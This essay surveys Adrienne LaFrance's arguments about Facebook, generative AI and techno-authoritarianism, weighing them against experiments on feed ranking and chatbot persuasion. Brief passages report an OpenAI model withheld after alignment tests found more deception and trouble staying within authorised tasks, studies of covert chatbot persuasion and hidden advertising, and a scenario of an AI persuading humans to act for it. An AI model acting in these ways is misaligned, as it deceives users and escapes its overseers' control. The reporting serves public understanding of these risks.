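# Adrienne LaFrance on concentrated AI power and democratic accountability

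## Facebook as a case of unelected power

Adrienne LaFrance is an American journalist who covers technology, politics and the media. She joined the US magazine *The Atlantic* as a technology editor in 2014, and Nieman Lab reported that she became its first female executive editor in 2019. She still held that post in September 2026, when *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) cited a staff memo from her and the editor in chief.

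Since 2020 LaFrance has argued in a run of essays that a few technology companies, and often one founder within each, make decisions for whole societies that never chose them, and that artificial intelligence extends this power. What she finds missing is, in short, democratic accountability: the ability of the people affected by a decision to learn of it, contest it, and sanction or replace those who made it. Her first target was what she calls the social web, meaning the large platforms on which people post and share, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter (now X). The main essays, all in *The Atlantic*, are these:

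- *Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine* (December 2020)
- *The Largest Autocracy on Earth* (September 2021), in print "Facebookland"
- *History Will Not Judge Us Kindly* (October 2021)
- *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* (2023), in print "In Defense of Humanity"
- *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism* (2024), in print "The Despots of Silicon Valley"

### The Doomsday Machine

The 2020 essay starts from a Cold War thought experiment. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the military strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer connected to a buried arsenal and to sensors in towns and cities across the United States. If radiation readings pointed to nuclear explosions in, say, three cities at once, the computer would set off enough warheads to kill everyone on Earth, and no person could stop it. The purpose was to deter anyone from starting a war that would end everything and so could not be won.

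Kahn still rejected the device. Even a tiny chance of error was too much when the error meant extinction. Giving the trigger to human leaders instead of a computer would not make it acceptable, because the machine would be, in words that LaFrance quotes, "still not controllable enough". She concludes that no machine by itself, and no one person, should have that much power.

In her account, Facebook violates both. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, pursued what she calls megascale, a user base so large that the platform can harm society just by existing. The word echoes "megadeath", the term for the destruction that Kahn's machine would cause. LaFrance had long wanted Zuckerberg to take responsibility for Facebook's content as a magazine editor would. By 2020 she thought this demand missed the point, because the harm came from Facebook's design and size, not only from negligence.

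In LaFrance's account, advertisers pay for large audiences that respond to what they see, so Facebook builds features such as reaction buttons, which make responding quick and frequent. Users then share ideas likely to provoke a strong reaction. Each click also helps an algorithm refine its profile of the user. Advertisers, political campaigns and propagandists can use these profiles to aim messages at the people most open to them, as can Facebook itself, which controls what each user sees.

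Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for 2.7 billion monthly users, or one for every 180,000 people. LaFrance writes that they were too few, spoke too few languages and worked too few hours, and that the algorithm would always outpace them. She asked the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman how large a working community could be, and he put the best size at 20 to 20,000 people. Facebook had 135,000 times as many users as the upper figure. The range is one expert's judgment, given in an interview, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a site that Zuckerberg described in 2005 as a collection of separate communities. Many Facebook groups would fall within Zuckerman's range, though LaFrance could fairly reply that a single company ranks the posts in all of them.

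Some of LaFrance's evidence about violence is weaker than it looks. Mary McCord, a lawyer at Georgetown University, told her that McCord's institute had found Facebook postings in every case of extremist violence it had examined. But about 231 million American adults used Facebook each month in late 2020, so investigators would find postings by almost any group of Americans. LaFrance herself says the question of how much violence would never have happened without Facebook can't be answered.

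Just after the presidential election of November 2020, Zuckerberg authorised a change to Facebook's ranking algorithm that promoted news sources with a record of accuracy, such as NPR, and demoted highly partisan pages of both left and right. LaFrance, relying on reporting by *The New York Times*, takes this as proof that Facebook could reduce disinformation when it wanted to, and as a reminder that one company can change what billions of people see. The *Times* had reported that reducing harmful content also reduced engagement, and LaFrance says that Facebook chose to keep enough of that content in the feed to bring people back.

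The same essay also says that no one, "not even Mark Zuckerberg", can control the product, which is hard to reconcile with his being able to turn a dial and change the news that billions of people get. Both statements can be true if he can set the general mix of the feed but cannot foresee or catch what people will do with it. Still, the complaint that Facebook is beyond its maker's control is different from the complaint that he has too much power, and the essay makes both without quite settling on one.

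LaFrance concedes that the comparison has limits. Facebook cannot flatten a city in an instant, and it began with a bored and slightly drunk student, whereas strategists conceived the Doomsday Machine to prevent the end of the world. She still calls megascale "nearly the existential threat that megadeath is", but her evidence does not support that claim. She also does not mention that Facebook's engineers can change a ranking rule and later change it back, as they did that winter, while Kahn's machine acts once and irreversibly.

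### A state without citizens

*The Largest Autocracy on Earth* compares Facebook to a nation. LaFrance writes that a nation needs land, a currency, a philosophy of governance and people. Facebook lacked only the land. It was developing a digital currency, Diem, and Zuckerberg had issued principles of government such as "Connectivity is a human right". It also had 2.9 billion monthly users, more than the populations of China and India combined. Zuckerberg had already made the comparison in 2009, when Facebook had 175 million users. He wrote that if it were a country, it would be the sixth most populous in the world, and he called its terms of service a "governing document".

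The comparison also raises the question of who governs, and by what right. Zuckerberg held about 58 percent of the voting shares, so no coalition of other shareholders could outvote him. In 2018 the company announced an Oversight Board to rule on hard cases of content moderation, but Facebook hires and pays its members. LaFrance compares the arrangement to a Potemkin village, a false front, which is a little too dismissive. She herself reported a month later that the board had ruled against an indefinite ban on Donald Trump, after which Facebook set an end date, and that the board had publicly rebuked the company for withholding information. The board could embarrass Zuckerberg and sometimes bind him on a single case, but it could not remove him.

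LaFrance argues that Facebook harms more than the people who choose to use it. One could object that Facebook is unlike an autocracy because people choose it and can leave, and because it has no police or army. LaFrance grants the first point, describing users as individuals who "choose to live under Zuckerberg's rule". Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, had likened the product to sugar, which adults may eat to excess if they like. LaFrance replies that the freedom to harm oneself does not include the freedom to harm a democratic society. Quitting does not protect anyone from an election distorted by other people's feeds, and if a billion users left, nearly two billion would remain. Her reply works only if the feeds do distort elections, which is a factual question.

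### What the company knew

LaFrance's best evidence came from inside Facebook. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many internal documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. *The Atlantic* was one of more than a dozen news organisations that obtained redacted copies. LaFrance drew on thousands of pages from 2017 to 2021 for *History Will Not Judge Us Kindly*. The title comes from a message an employee wrote on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol.

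The documents show that Facebook's algorithm had given an "angry" reaction more weight than a plain "like", so posts that made people angry spread further. Researchers at the company found that cutting that weight to zero reduced users' exposure to hate speech, bullying, violent posts and misinformation about civic matters by up to 5 percent. Facebook made the change in September 2020 and kept it. Earlier, in April 2020, employees had proposed that the feed stop promoting posts merely because a user's friends had reacted to them. Tests indicated that this would slow the spread of hateful and violence-inciting material, but according to Haugen's filing, Zuckerberg rejected the proposal.

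A political activist founded the Facebook group "Stop the Steal" the day after the 2020 election to claim that Democrats were stealing it. The group reached 333,000 members in less than 24 hours. Facebook shut it down promptly, but copies appeared and the movement spread to other platforms. LaFrance argues that Facebook was a catalyst for the Capitol attack, not a passive tool, because it made the organising visible to everyone and gave recruits a sense of strength in numbers. A company spokesperson told her that the idea that Facebook had played an instrumental role was "absurd".

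LaFrance concludes that the documents leave little doubt about Facebook's "crucial role" in advancing authoritarianism, but they support the narrower claim that the company studied harmful content on its platform, knew several ways to reduce it, and adopted some and refused others for reasons the public could not see. The internal tests measured what people saw, not whether it changed their politics. The employees who blamed themselves on 6 January were giving an opinion, though a better informed one than most.

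### Experiments on the feed

Outside researchers have since tested that missing step. The largest effort was a partnership between academics and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, around the 2020 election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 consenting American users. For three months, they showed a randomly chosen part of the sample fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Such posts made up 36 percent of what those users saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group. The researchers detected no change on eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the typical spread in people's answers.

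Two companion experiments had similar results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds while uncivil content fell by almost half. Polarization did not measurably change. In the other experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feed, one of the remedies LaFrance proposed in 2021. Users saw less material from untrustworthy sources and less political news overall, but again their attitudes did not measurably change.

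These findings count against the view that Facebook's ranking radicalises its users, but they do not rule it out. Meta helped to shape the research questions and the study designs. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the project, judged that this compromised the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous. Three months may also be too short to show an effect. Because the experiments changed only some users' feeds, they could not capture how politicians and publishers learn from the ranking what to post, a gap that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes.

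A more specific problem involves the episode LaFrance wrote about. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed around the 2020 election, while the experiment of Guess and colleagues was running. The ordinary feed was the control condition, but Guess and colleagues' published paper did not report the changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24 percent then. The control condition was therefore partly an emergency feed designed to be cleaner than usual. Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment over the same dates. The criticism applies more directly to the findings about what people saw than to the null results for attitudes.

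Evidence from X, which researchers have studied without the company's help, suggests the effects are modest. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, wrote a browser extension that reordered users' feeds as they loaded. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension pushed these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, which left feeds unchanged for the first three days. The 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reports users' feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control group, users who saw fewer of these posts warmed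 by 2.1 points, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5.

Piccardi and colleagues equate that shift with roughly three years of growth in partisan dislike in the United States. The comparison is striking for a one-week treatment, but the estimates are imprecise, and the lower bound for the warming effect is only 0.15 points. The participants were also all partisans using X on a computer, and the researchers did not check whether the shift lasted beyond the day after.

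A later study may explain why the Meta experiments found so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. People who moved the other way did not shift back. The study found that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. If Facebook works similarly, changing the feed in 2020 would reveal little about how years on the platform had already affected users. That remains a conjecture, since X under Elon Musk in 2023 was a different product, and even there the researchers detected no effect on party loyalty.

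### Influence and power

In her essays, LaFrance tends not to separate two claims. The first is that Facebook changes what people believe and do for the worse, and the second is that nobody should hold such power, whatever its measured effect. The experiments support a weaker version of the first claim, that ranking strongly changes what people see and sometimes shifts their feelings and opinions by a few points. Small shifts can still matter at Facebook's scale. In 2010 Facebook showed an election-day message to 61 million Americans, and *Social influence and political mobilization* estimates that it produced about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. That is well under one percent of the people who got the message, but more than enough to decide a close election if a company chose the recipients for that purpose.

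The second claim does not depend on such numbers. Kahn did not need the Doomsday Machine to go off to conclude that nobody should build it. LaFrance argues along these lines in 2021 against sceptics who say that Facebook's algorithms "aren't magic" and its advertising is poorly targeted. She answers that all of this may be true but is no comfort, because a crude tool that only one company controls can still influence a very large network.

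Newspaper owners and broadcasters also hold unelected power, as does LaFrance herself as executive editor of *The Atlantic*. Facebook differs from them less in the amount of influence it has than in whether outsiders can see it. Every subscriber to a magazine can read the same issue and complain about it, but no two people see the same Facebook feed. Joshua Geltzer, a former White House counterterrorism official, told LaFrance that he did not know what others were seeing. The best illustration is the 63 emergency changes, which LaFrance could not have used in 2020. Bagchi and colleagues wrote that four years later the public still did not know the timing or exact effects of most of them.

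The two claims call for different remedies. A better ranking formula might fix what the feed does to people, and most of the measures LaFrance lists in 2021 are of this kind, such as slowing groups that grow too fast. It would not fix the problem of one man deciding, because he would still choose the formula. Only a few of her proposals address this second problem, chiefly a public display of what is spreading and published rules for groups. In 2020 she doubted that regulation could do much, a view she later changed. The emergency feed Facebook used that winter was a less harmful formula, and some employees say the company gave it up for the sake of growth.

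## The arrival of generative AI and the call for a humanist movement

By the summer of 2023 LaFrance had turned from Facebook to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the best known of them, about six months earlier. *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* repeats her complaint about concentrated power. Most of her proposals in 2021 were changes that Facebook could make to its product, but in 2023 she addressed the public and called for a cultural movement to decide what people want to keep for themselves as AI advances.

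### Emerson in Paris

LaFrance opens the essay in Paris on 13 July 1833, when Ralph Waldo Emerson, a former minister from Boston, visited the natural history collection at the city's botanical garden. Looking at butterflies, seashells and lumps of amber, he felt overwhelmed by how closely everything in nature, including people, was connected. The experience led him to write "The Uses of Natural History". LaFrance says he put naturalism at the centre of intellectual life in "a technologically chaotic age".

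Emerson became the leading figure among the transcendentalists, a circle of New England writers that included Henry David Thoreau and Margaret Fuller. Mills and railways were changing the region, and the transcendentalists responded with ideas about how to live and think in an industrial society, not with a plan to stop the factories. They wanted people to observe nature at first hand and trust their own judgment over custom.

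LaFrance thinks AI calls for a similar response. The essay's subtitle calls for "a cultural and philosophical movement" to meet the rise of artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. She discussed the essay on New York public radio that June, and the station's summary, WNYC's *A Call for a Humanist Movement to Balance AI* (2023), says we need a present-day Ralph Waldo Emerson.

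Emerson's ideas suit the subject fairly well. He thought the worst thing a thinker could do was to accept other people's opinions instead of forming his own, and a chatbot trained on other people's writing can supply such opinions on any topic in seconds. The parallel is weaker on power. A mill owner in 1833 controlled the working day of a few hundred people, while a company with a popular chatbot can change the answers that hundreds of millions get. Self-reliance, practised one person at a time, may not be enough to counter that power.

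### Ideals and ground rules

In *The Coming Humanist Renaissance*, LaFrance writes that the power of "today's tech barons" is so concentrated that ordinary people can seem to have no hope of influencing machines that will soon be "cognitively superior to us all". She still argues that there is "tremendous power in defining ideals", even ideals that people never reach, and that with so much at stake we have to try.

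She then proposes some norms, the first of which is that people should disclose whenever an AI is present in a communication or has helped to produce it. She hopes this will encourage people to create "more-human (and human-only) spaces" and a less anonymous web. She also wants people to recommit to meeting in person, above all for learning and creative collaboration, where the pandemic showed that video calls are a poor substitute. She writes that clicking "Like" is not friendship and that a conversation with an AI is "an illusion of connection".

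The disclosure rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone who has software tidy a sentence and someone who has a chatbot write a whole letter have both used AI in communication. If both must disclose, the recipient learns little, but if only the second must, somebody has to decide how much AI use requires disclosure.

Human-only spaces already exist on a small scale. A reader's letter in Commonweal's *Wrestling and Fretting* thanks the magazine for its policy of publishing only articles written without AI assistance. A magazine can do this because its editors know their contributors, but it is harder for an open forum. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, even though the forum's rules already forbade undisclosed AI. To enforce such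 a rule, a forum would need a way to check that its members are human, which is presumably the purpose of the less anonymous web. But anonymity also protects whistleblowers and dissidents, and the companies best placed to verify everyone's identity are the large platforms whose power LaFrance wants to reduce.

### Companionship "tangled up in commerce"

LaFrance expanded on her views in June 2023 on the first episode of *Technically Optimistic*, a podcast from Emerson Collective, the company that owns *The Atlantic*. She told the host, Raffi Krikorian, that AI was possibly the most consequential technology humans had ever made, that it would save lives, and that its scientific potential was immense. She was also excited about AI-enhanced art, and pointed out that people once scoffed at photography. But she asked what people stand to lose along the way, and whether they are comfortable with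 the trade.

Asked what the technology made her think about humanity, LaFrance said that what makes us human is that we die, an answer she called "sort of dark." Because our time is limited, she said, we feel an urgency to seek knowledge and one another. Other animals die too, so her argument has to depend on a point she makes a little later, that people bring to their work a sense of their own finite existence. Her view has an advantage over the many defences of human uniqueness that name something machines can't do, which fail when a machine does it. She grants that machines can already make provocative art, and a better model would not undermine her view. But mortality doesn't help much in deciding which activities people should keep for themselves. Her examples of what might be lost are more useful for that, such as the dulling of artistic and intellectual instincts in someone who hands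 nearly everything to AI and keeps one favourite hobby.

Krikorian then asked how people should resist machines that talk, given that humans will anthropomorphise a rock. LaFrance answered that one of her biggest concerns was that people would find what feels like real connection with machines, and that these relationships would be "tangled up in commerce". Large companies would build the tools and want to profit from people's engagement and collect their data. She had seen this in the social web and expected AI to be even more engaging. She worried that a profit-driven format would make it harder for people to see that there was no real person on the other side, leaving room for "real damage and corruption", though she did not think such products were inherently bad.

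In *The Atlantic* in 2024, LaFrance cited a precedent from 2012, when Facebook secretly altered users' feeds to measure how far it could influence their emotions.

### How persuasive chatbots are

In 2023 this was mostly an extrapolation from social media, but there is now much better evidence on whether chatbots can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions. They helped to pick the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat,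 the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The professionals increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

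The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. "Cognitively superior" therefore overstates the result, though the distinction may not matter much to someone talking to a commercial chatbot, which has no such limits.

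More worryingly, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on giving.

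These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who openly argued a case. LaFrance worried about influence that people don't recognise, and a field experiment comes closer to testing that. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit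 through a debate.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot quietly reverses its users' politics, but it is less reassuring about commerce. The covert version could act only when users raised economic policy, which people seldom do with a chatbot. They do ask which phone or mattress to buy, often just before they buy it, and many have no firm preference to overcome. In May 2026, AIhub, an AI research news site, published an article on research suggesting that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising and that users probably wouldn't notice. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking AI avatars, reviews earlier work indicating that conversational AI can steer consumers' decisions without their reliably being aware of it, and that people detect few of the manipulative turns in a conversation.

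LaFrance conflates persuasion with manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly measured the effect of open argument, though some of the claims were false. A product recommendation that a company has secretly sold to an advertiser is manipulation, even if every fact in it is true.

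Neither experiment tested the companionship LaFrance had in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues used strangers, and they note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A person who has confided in a chatbot for a year may respond to it more as they would to a friend. That would make LaFrance's worry more serious, but these experiments cannot show whether it happens.

It is unclear how much of this is happening outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and that there is no evidence of this. This is a fair point about elections, which many people watch, but outsiders would find much less evidence of an advertisement hidden in a private chat.

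### What disclosure can do

LaFrance's most concrete proposal is disclosure, but two studies suggest that it does little to protect people from persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how much the messages persuaded them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested a more direct warning in conversations designed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still dropped by 9.1 points, and the study did not detect that the warning weakened the effect, although it could not rule out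 a modest reduction.

Teaching people something about what a machine might be doing may work better than only telling them it is present. *Whale You Go Green?* reviews research that includes a case where a warning at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to comply. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction gave some protection.

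LaFrance's stated reason for disclosure, however, was to help people build spaces for one another. A label serves that purpose if it shows people whom they are dealing with, so that they can leave if they like, as some probably would. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a political campaign contacting them through either a human or a chatbot. It reports one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. People may therefore object to an AI campaigner even if its arguments would persuade them, and LaFrance's movement could build on that objection.

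### Whether norms can restrain companies

The obvious objection is that a cultural movement is too weak to constrain AI companies, which answer to investors and customers and have no obligation to follow an essay about Emerson. On the podcast, LaFrance herself called the idea of a humanist renaissance "maybe grandiose and possibly cheesy" and said she might be too optimistic.

LaFrance said too many people had passively accepted the internet and the social web, assuming that the big technology companies were so powerful that everyone would have to live with the result. That assumption adds to the companies' power. If enough people define how they want to use the technology, they can change cultural norms, which govern use directly and can then inform regulation, "if that's appropriate". She thinks an ideal is worth stating even if it is unreachable, because people who have no idea what they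 want cannot ask a company or a legislature for it.

The transcendentalists are an awkward precedent for the idea that norms change first and law follows. Their ideals did have political force, since Thoreau's essay on civil disobedience influenced Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr., but that took generations. Shortening the factory day took unions and legislation. Law can also come before norms. Many drivers started wearing seat belts because a law required it, and only later came to think it careless not to.

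The persuasion experiments suggest that people's habits can do a good deal to limit their exposure to AI persuasion, but can't ensure that what the AI tells them is accurate. Velez and colleagues found a large effect only when people had an openly persuasive conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI, since each conversation's effect fades. A culture that kept friendship and learning mostly among people would reduce that exposure. But if users can't tell true claims from false ones, self-reliance won't protect them in the conversations they do have. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on the audience.

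The same is true of what a chatbot will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will defend. They raise this as a possibility and have not observed it. It is the closest match to LaFrance's complaint about Facebook, where one man chose the formula for everyone's feed. Norms for users would still leave suppliers to decide which positions their models defend.

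### A different fear from loss of control

Krikorian introduced the podcast with another common worry, that AI is "something uncontrollable" that nobody can stop once it is loose. In that scenario, the AI pursues aims that no person chose. Tadepalli describes a version in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself persuades humans to act for it.

The danger LaFrance describes in these interviews doesn't depend on such a rebellion. A companion chatbot that did exactly what its company wanted, and kept lonely people talking so that the company could sell to them, would be a complete success by the standards of engineers who worry about control, but it would also be what she warned against. Better technical control over AI could even make the problem worse by helping owners carry out their choices more effectively.

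LaFrance's essay *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* combines the two fears, since it expects superintelligence and also blames tech barons. If machines become superior to everyone, it is unclear why the barons would still control them or why human norms would bind the machines. The essay is most persuasive about the period before that, while companies still decide what the machines do and the public can still object.

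## OpenAI, the Andreessen manifesto and the charge of techno-authoritarianism

By January 2024 LaFrance was calling what she had been criticising "authoritarian technocracy". Technocracy means rule by technical experts in place of elected representatives. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, the print version of *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism*, LaFrance (2024) argues that the people who run the big technology companies share this ideology.

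She says these leaders believe that technological progress of any kind is good, and that anyone who can build a thing should build it. They prize the free flow of information whatever its quality, regard privacy as outdated, and look forward to machines more intelligent than people. Above all, they believe nobody should constrain their power. She argues that their products impose these beliefs on a population that is "neither consulted nor, usually, meaningfully informed".

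LaFrance's complaint that tech leaders don't consult the public would stand even if she were wrong about their beliefs. A company can release a product to a billion people without asking them, simply to make money. LaFrance herself calls these leaders greedy, hypocritical and obsessed with status. She also says that many of them profess free speech but turn on their critics, which looks more like vanity than doctrine. Her claim that a "clear and coherent ideology" underlies their behaviour therefore needs separate evidence, and she offers two main examples, OpenAI and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

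LaFrance grants that AI could cure diseases and recover lost knowledge, but says that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are repeating the "mass scaling and monopolization of the social web" and racing to build faster and earn more. Monopoly and racing are nearly opposite problems, though, because a monopolist has no rivals to beat and could wait. By late 2026 the race was the better description, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold leading models and Chinese developers were not far behind. Chatbot users can also switch more easily than Facebook users, who stayed because their friends were there. There are still few leading developers, as LaFrance expected, but mainly because so few companies can pay for the computing.

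### OpenAI's board and its limits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) in a way that served the public. In LaFrance's account, the founders thought the technology too powerful and dangerous to develop for commercial motives alone. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise capital. Microsoft invested $1 billion and later many billions more, while the nonprofit's board kept legal control.

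In November 2023 the board fired Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. LaFrance acknowledges that the episode was messy and that Altman may be the right person for the job, but she concludes that scale and profit "won decisively over safety concerns and public accountability".

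Her reading relies on reports that the directors thought Altman was putting speed ahead of safety. In March 2024, a few weeks after her essay appeared, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review and did not release the full report, so the review does not settle why the directors fired him, but their motive is less certain than her conclusion requires.

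"Public accountability" also poorly describes the side that lost. Had the board prevailed, four directors whom the public had not elected would have settled the company's future. Their main public explanation for dismissing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The episode does show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives it little control when an investor and the staff can take the work elsewhere. That supports LaFrance's point about the weakness of OpenAI's safeguards, whatever the directors' reasons.

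The 2025 restructuring went less clearly in the investors' favour, since it removed the cap on their returns but did not give them control. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement it completed that October, the nonprofit appoints the board of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent.

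Voters in both states elect their attorneys general, so the public could remove the officials who had made OpenAI change its plans. But those officials negotiated in private, and at first almost the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, which made the nonprofit's board a weak check on the company.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a decision that is harder to reconcile with LaFrance's verdict. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

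If profit had won decisively at OpenAI in 2023, the company would probably have released the model anyway. Instead, it gave up a planned release on safety grounds. A company also has commercial reasons not to sell software that deceives its customers, and the delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, with no public involvement. LaFrance treats safety and accountability as having lost together, but a company can act carefully without being accountable to anyone.

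The next month there was a dispute over what outsiders get to know. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

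Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and the case does not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But OpenAI controls both the information that outside evaluators need and the careers of the people who might pass it on. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the public will have more trouble learning about the next model like GPT-6.1 Astra, especially if the company releases it.

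### Andreessen's case

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He has sat on Facebook's board since 2008. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) begins by arguing that economic growth can come from only three sources: more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that lasting growth has to come from technology because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He considers markets the best way to organise it because prices carry information that no central planner could collect.

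Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the economic value it produces and everyone else gets the rest. He infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". This is a strong reply to people who think founders take all the gains, but it has little bearing on LaFrance's complaint, because a founder who keeps 2 percent of the value may still make all the decisions.

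The manifesto makes its strongest claims about AI. Andreessen calls AI a universal problem solver and says that deaths it would have prevented, had it not been delayed, are "a form of murder". The reasoning has some merit, because people notice the victims of a new drug more readily than those who died waiting for one. But he counts only the lives AI might save. Someone who wants to delay a model because it might help to make a weapon is also trying to prevent deaths. Comparing the two policies would require estimating how many deaths each would prevent, which the manifesto doesn't attempt.

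LaFrance says Andreessen takes a reasonable position, that technology has greatly improved human life, and warps it into the view that any restraint under any circumstances is despicable. That is close to what he wrote about AI, but he was milder in conversation with Pethokoukis. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he says that every new technology brings risks, as fire did, and that people should harness the good and deal with the bad while moving forward. He objects there to the precautionary principle, which he describes as the idea that nobody may introduce a technology until someone proves it harmless, and plenty of people who are not extremists share that objection.

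LaFrance's sharpest passage is about the manifesto's description of its "enemy" as a class of credentialed experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and play God with other people's lives. She replies that this description very closely fits Andreessen and the rest of the Silicon Valley elite. It's a good retort, but it doesn't address his reasons for thinking that companies are accountable and officials are not.

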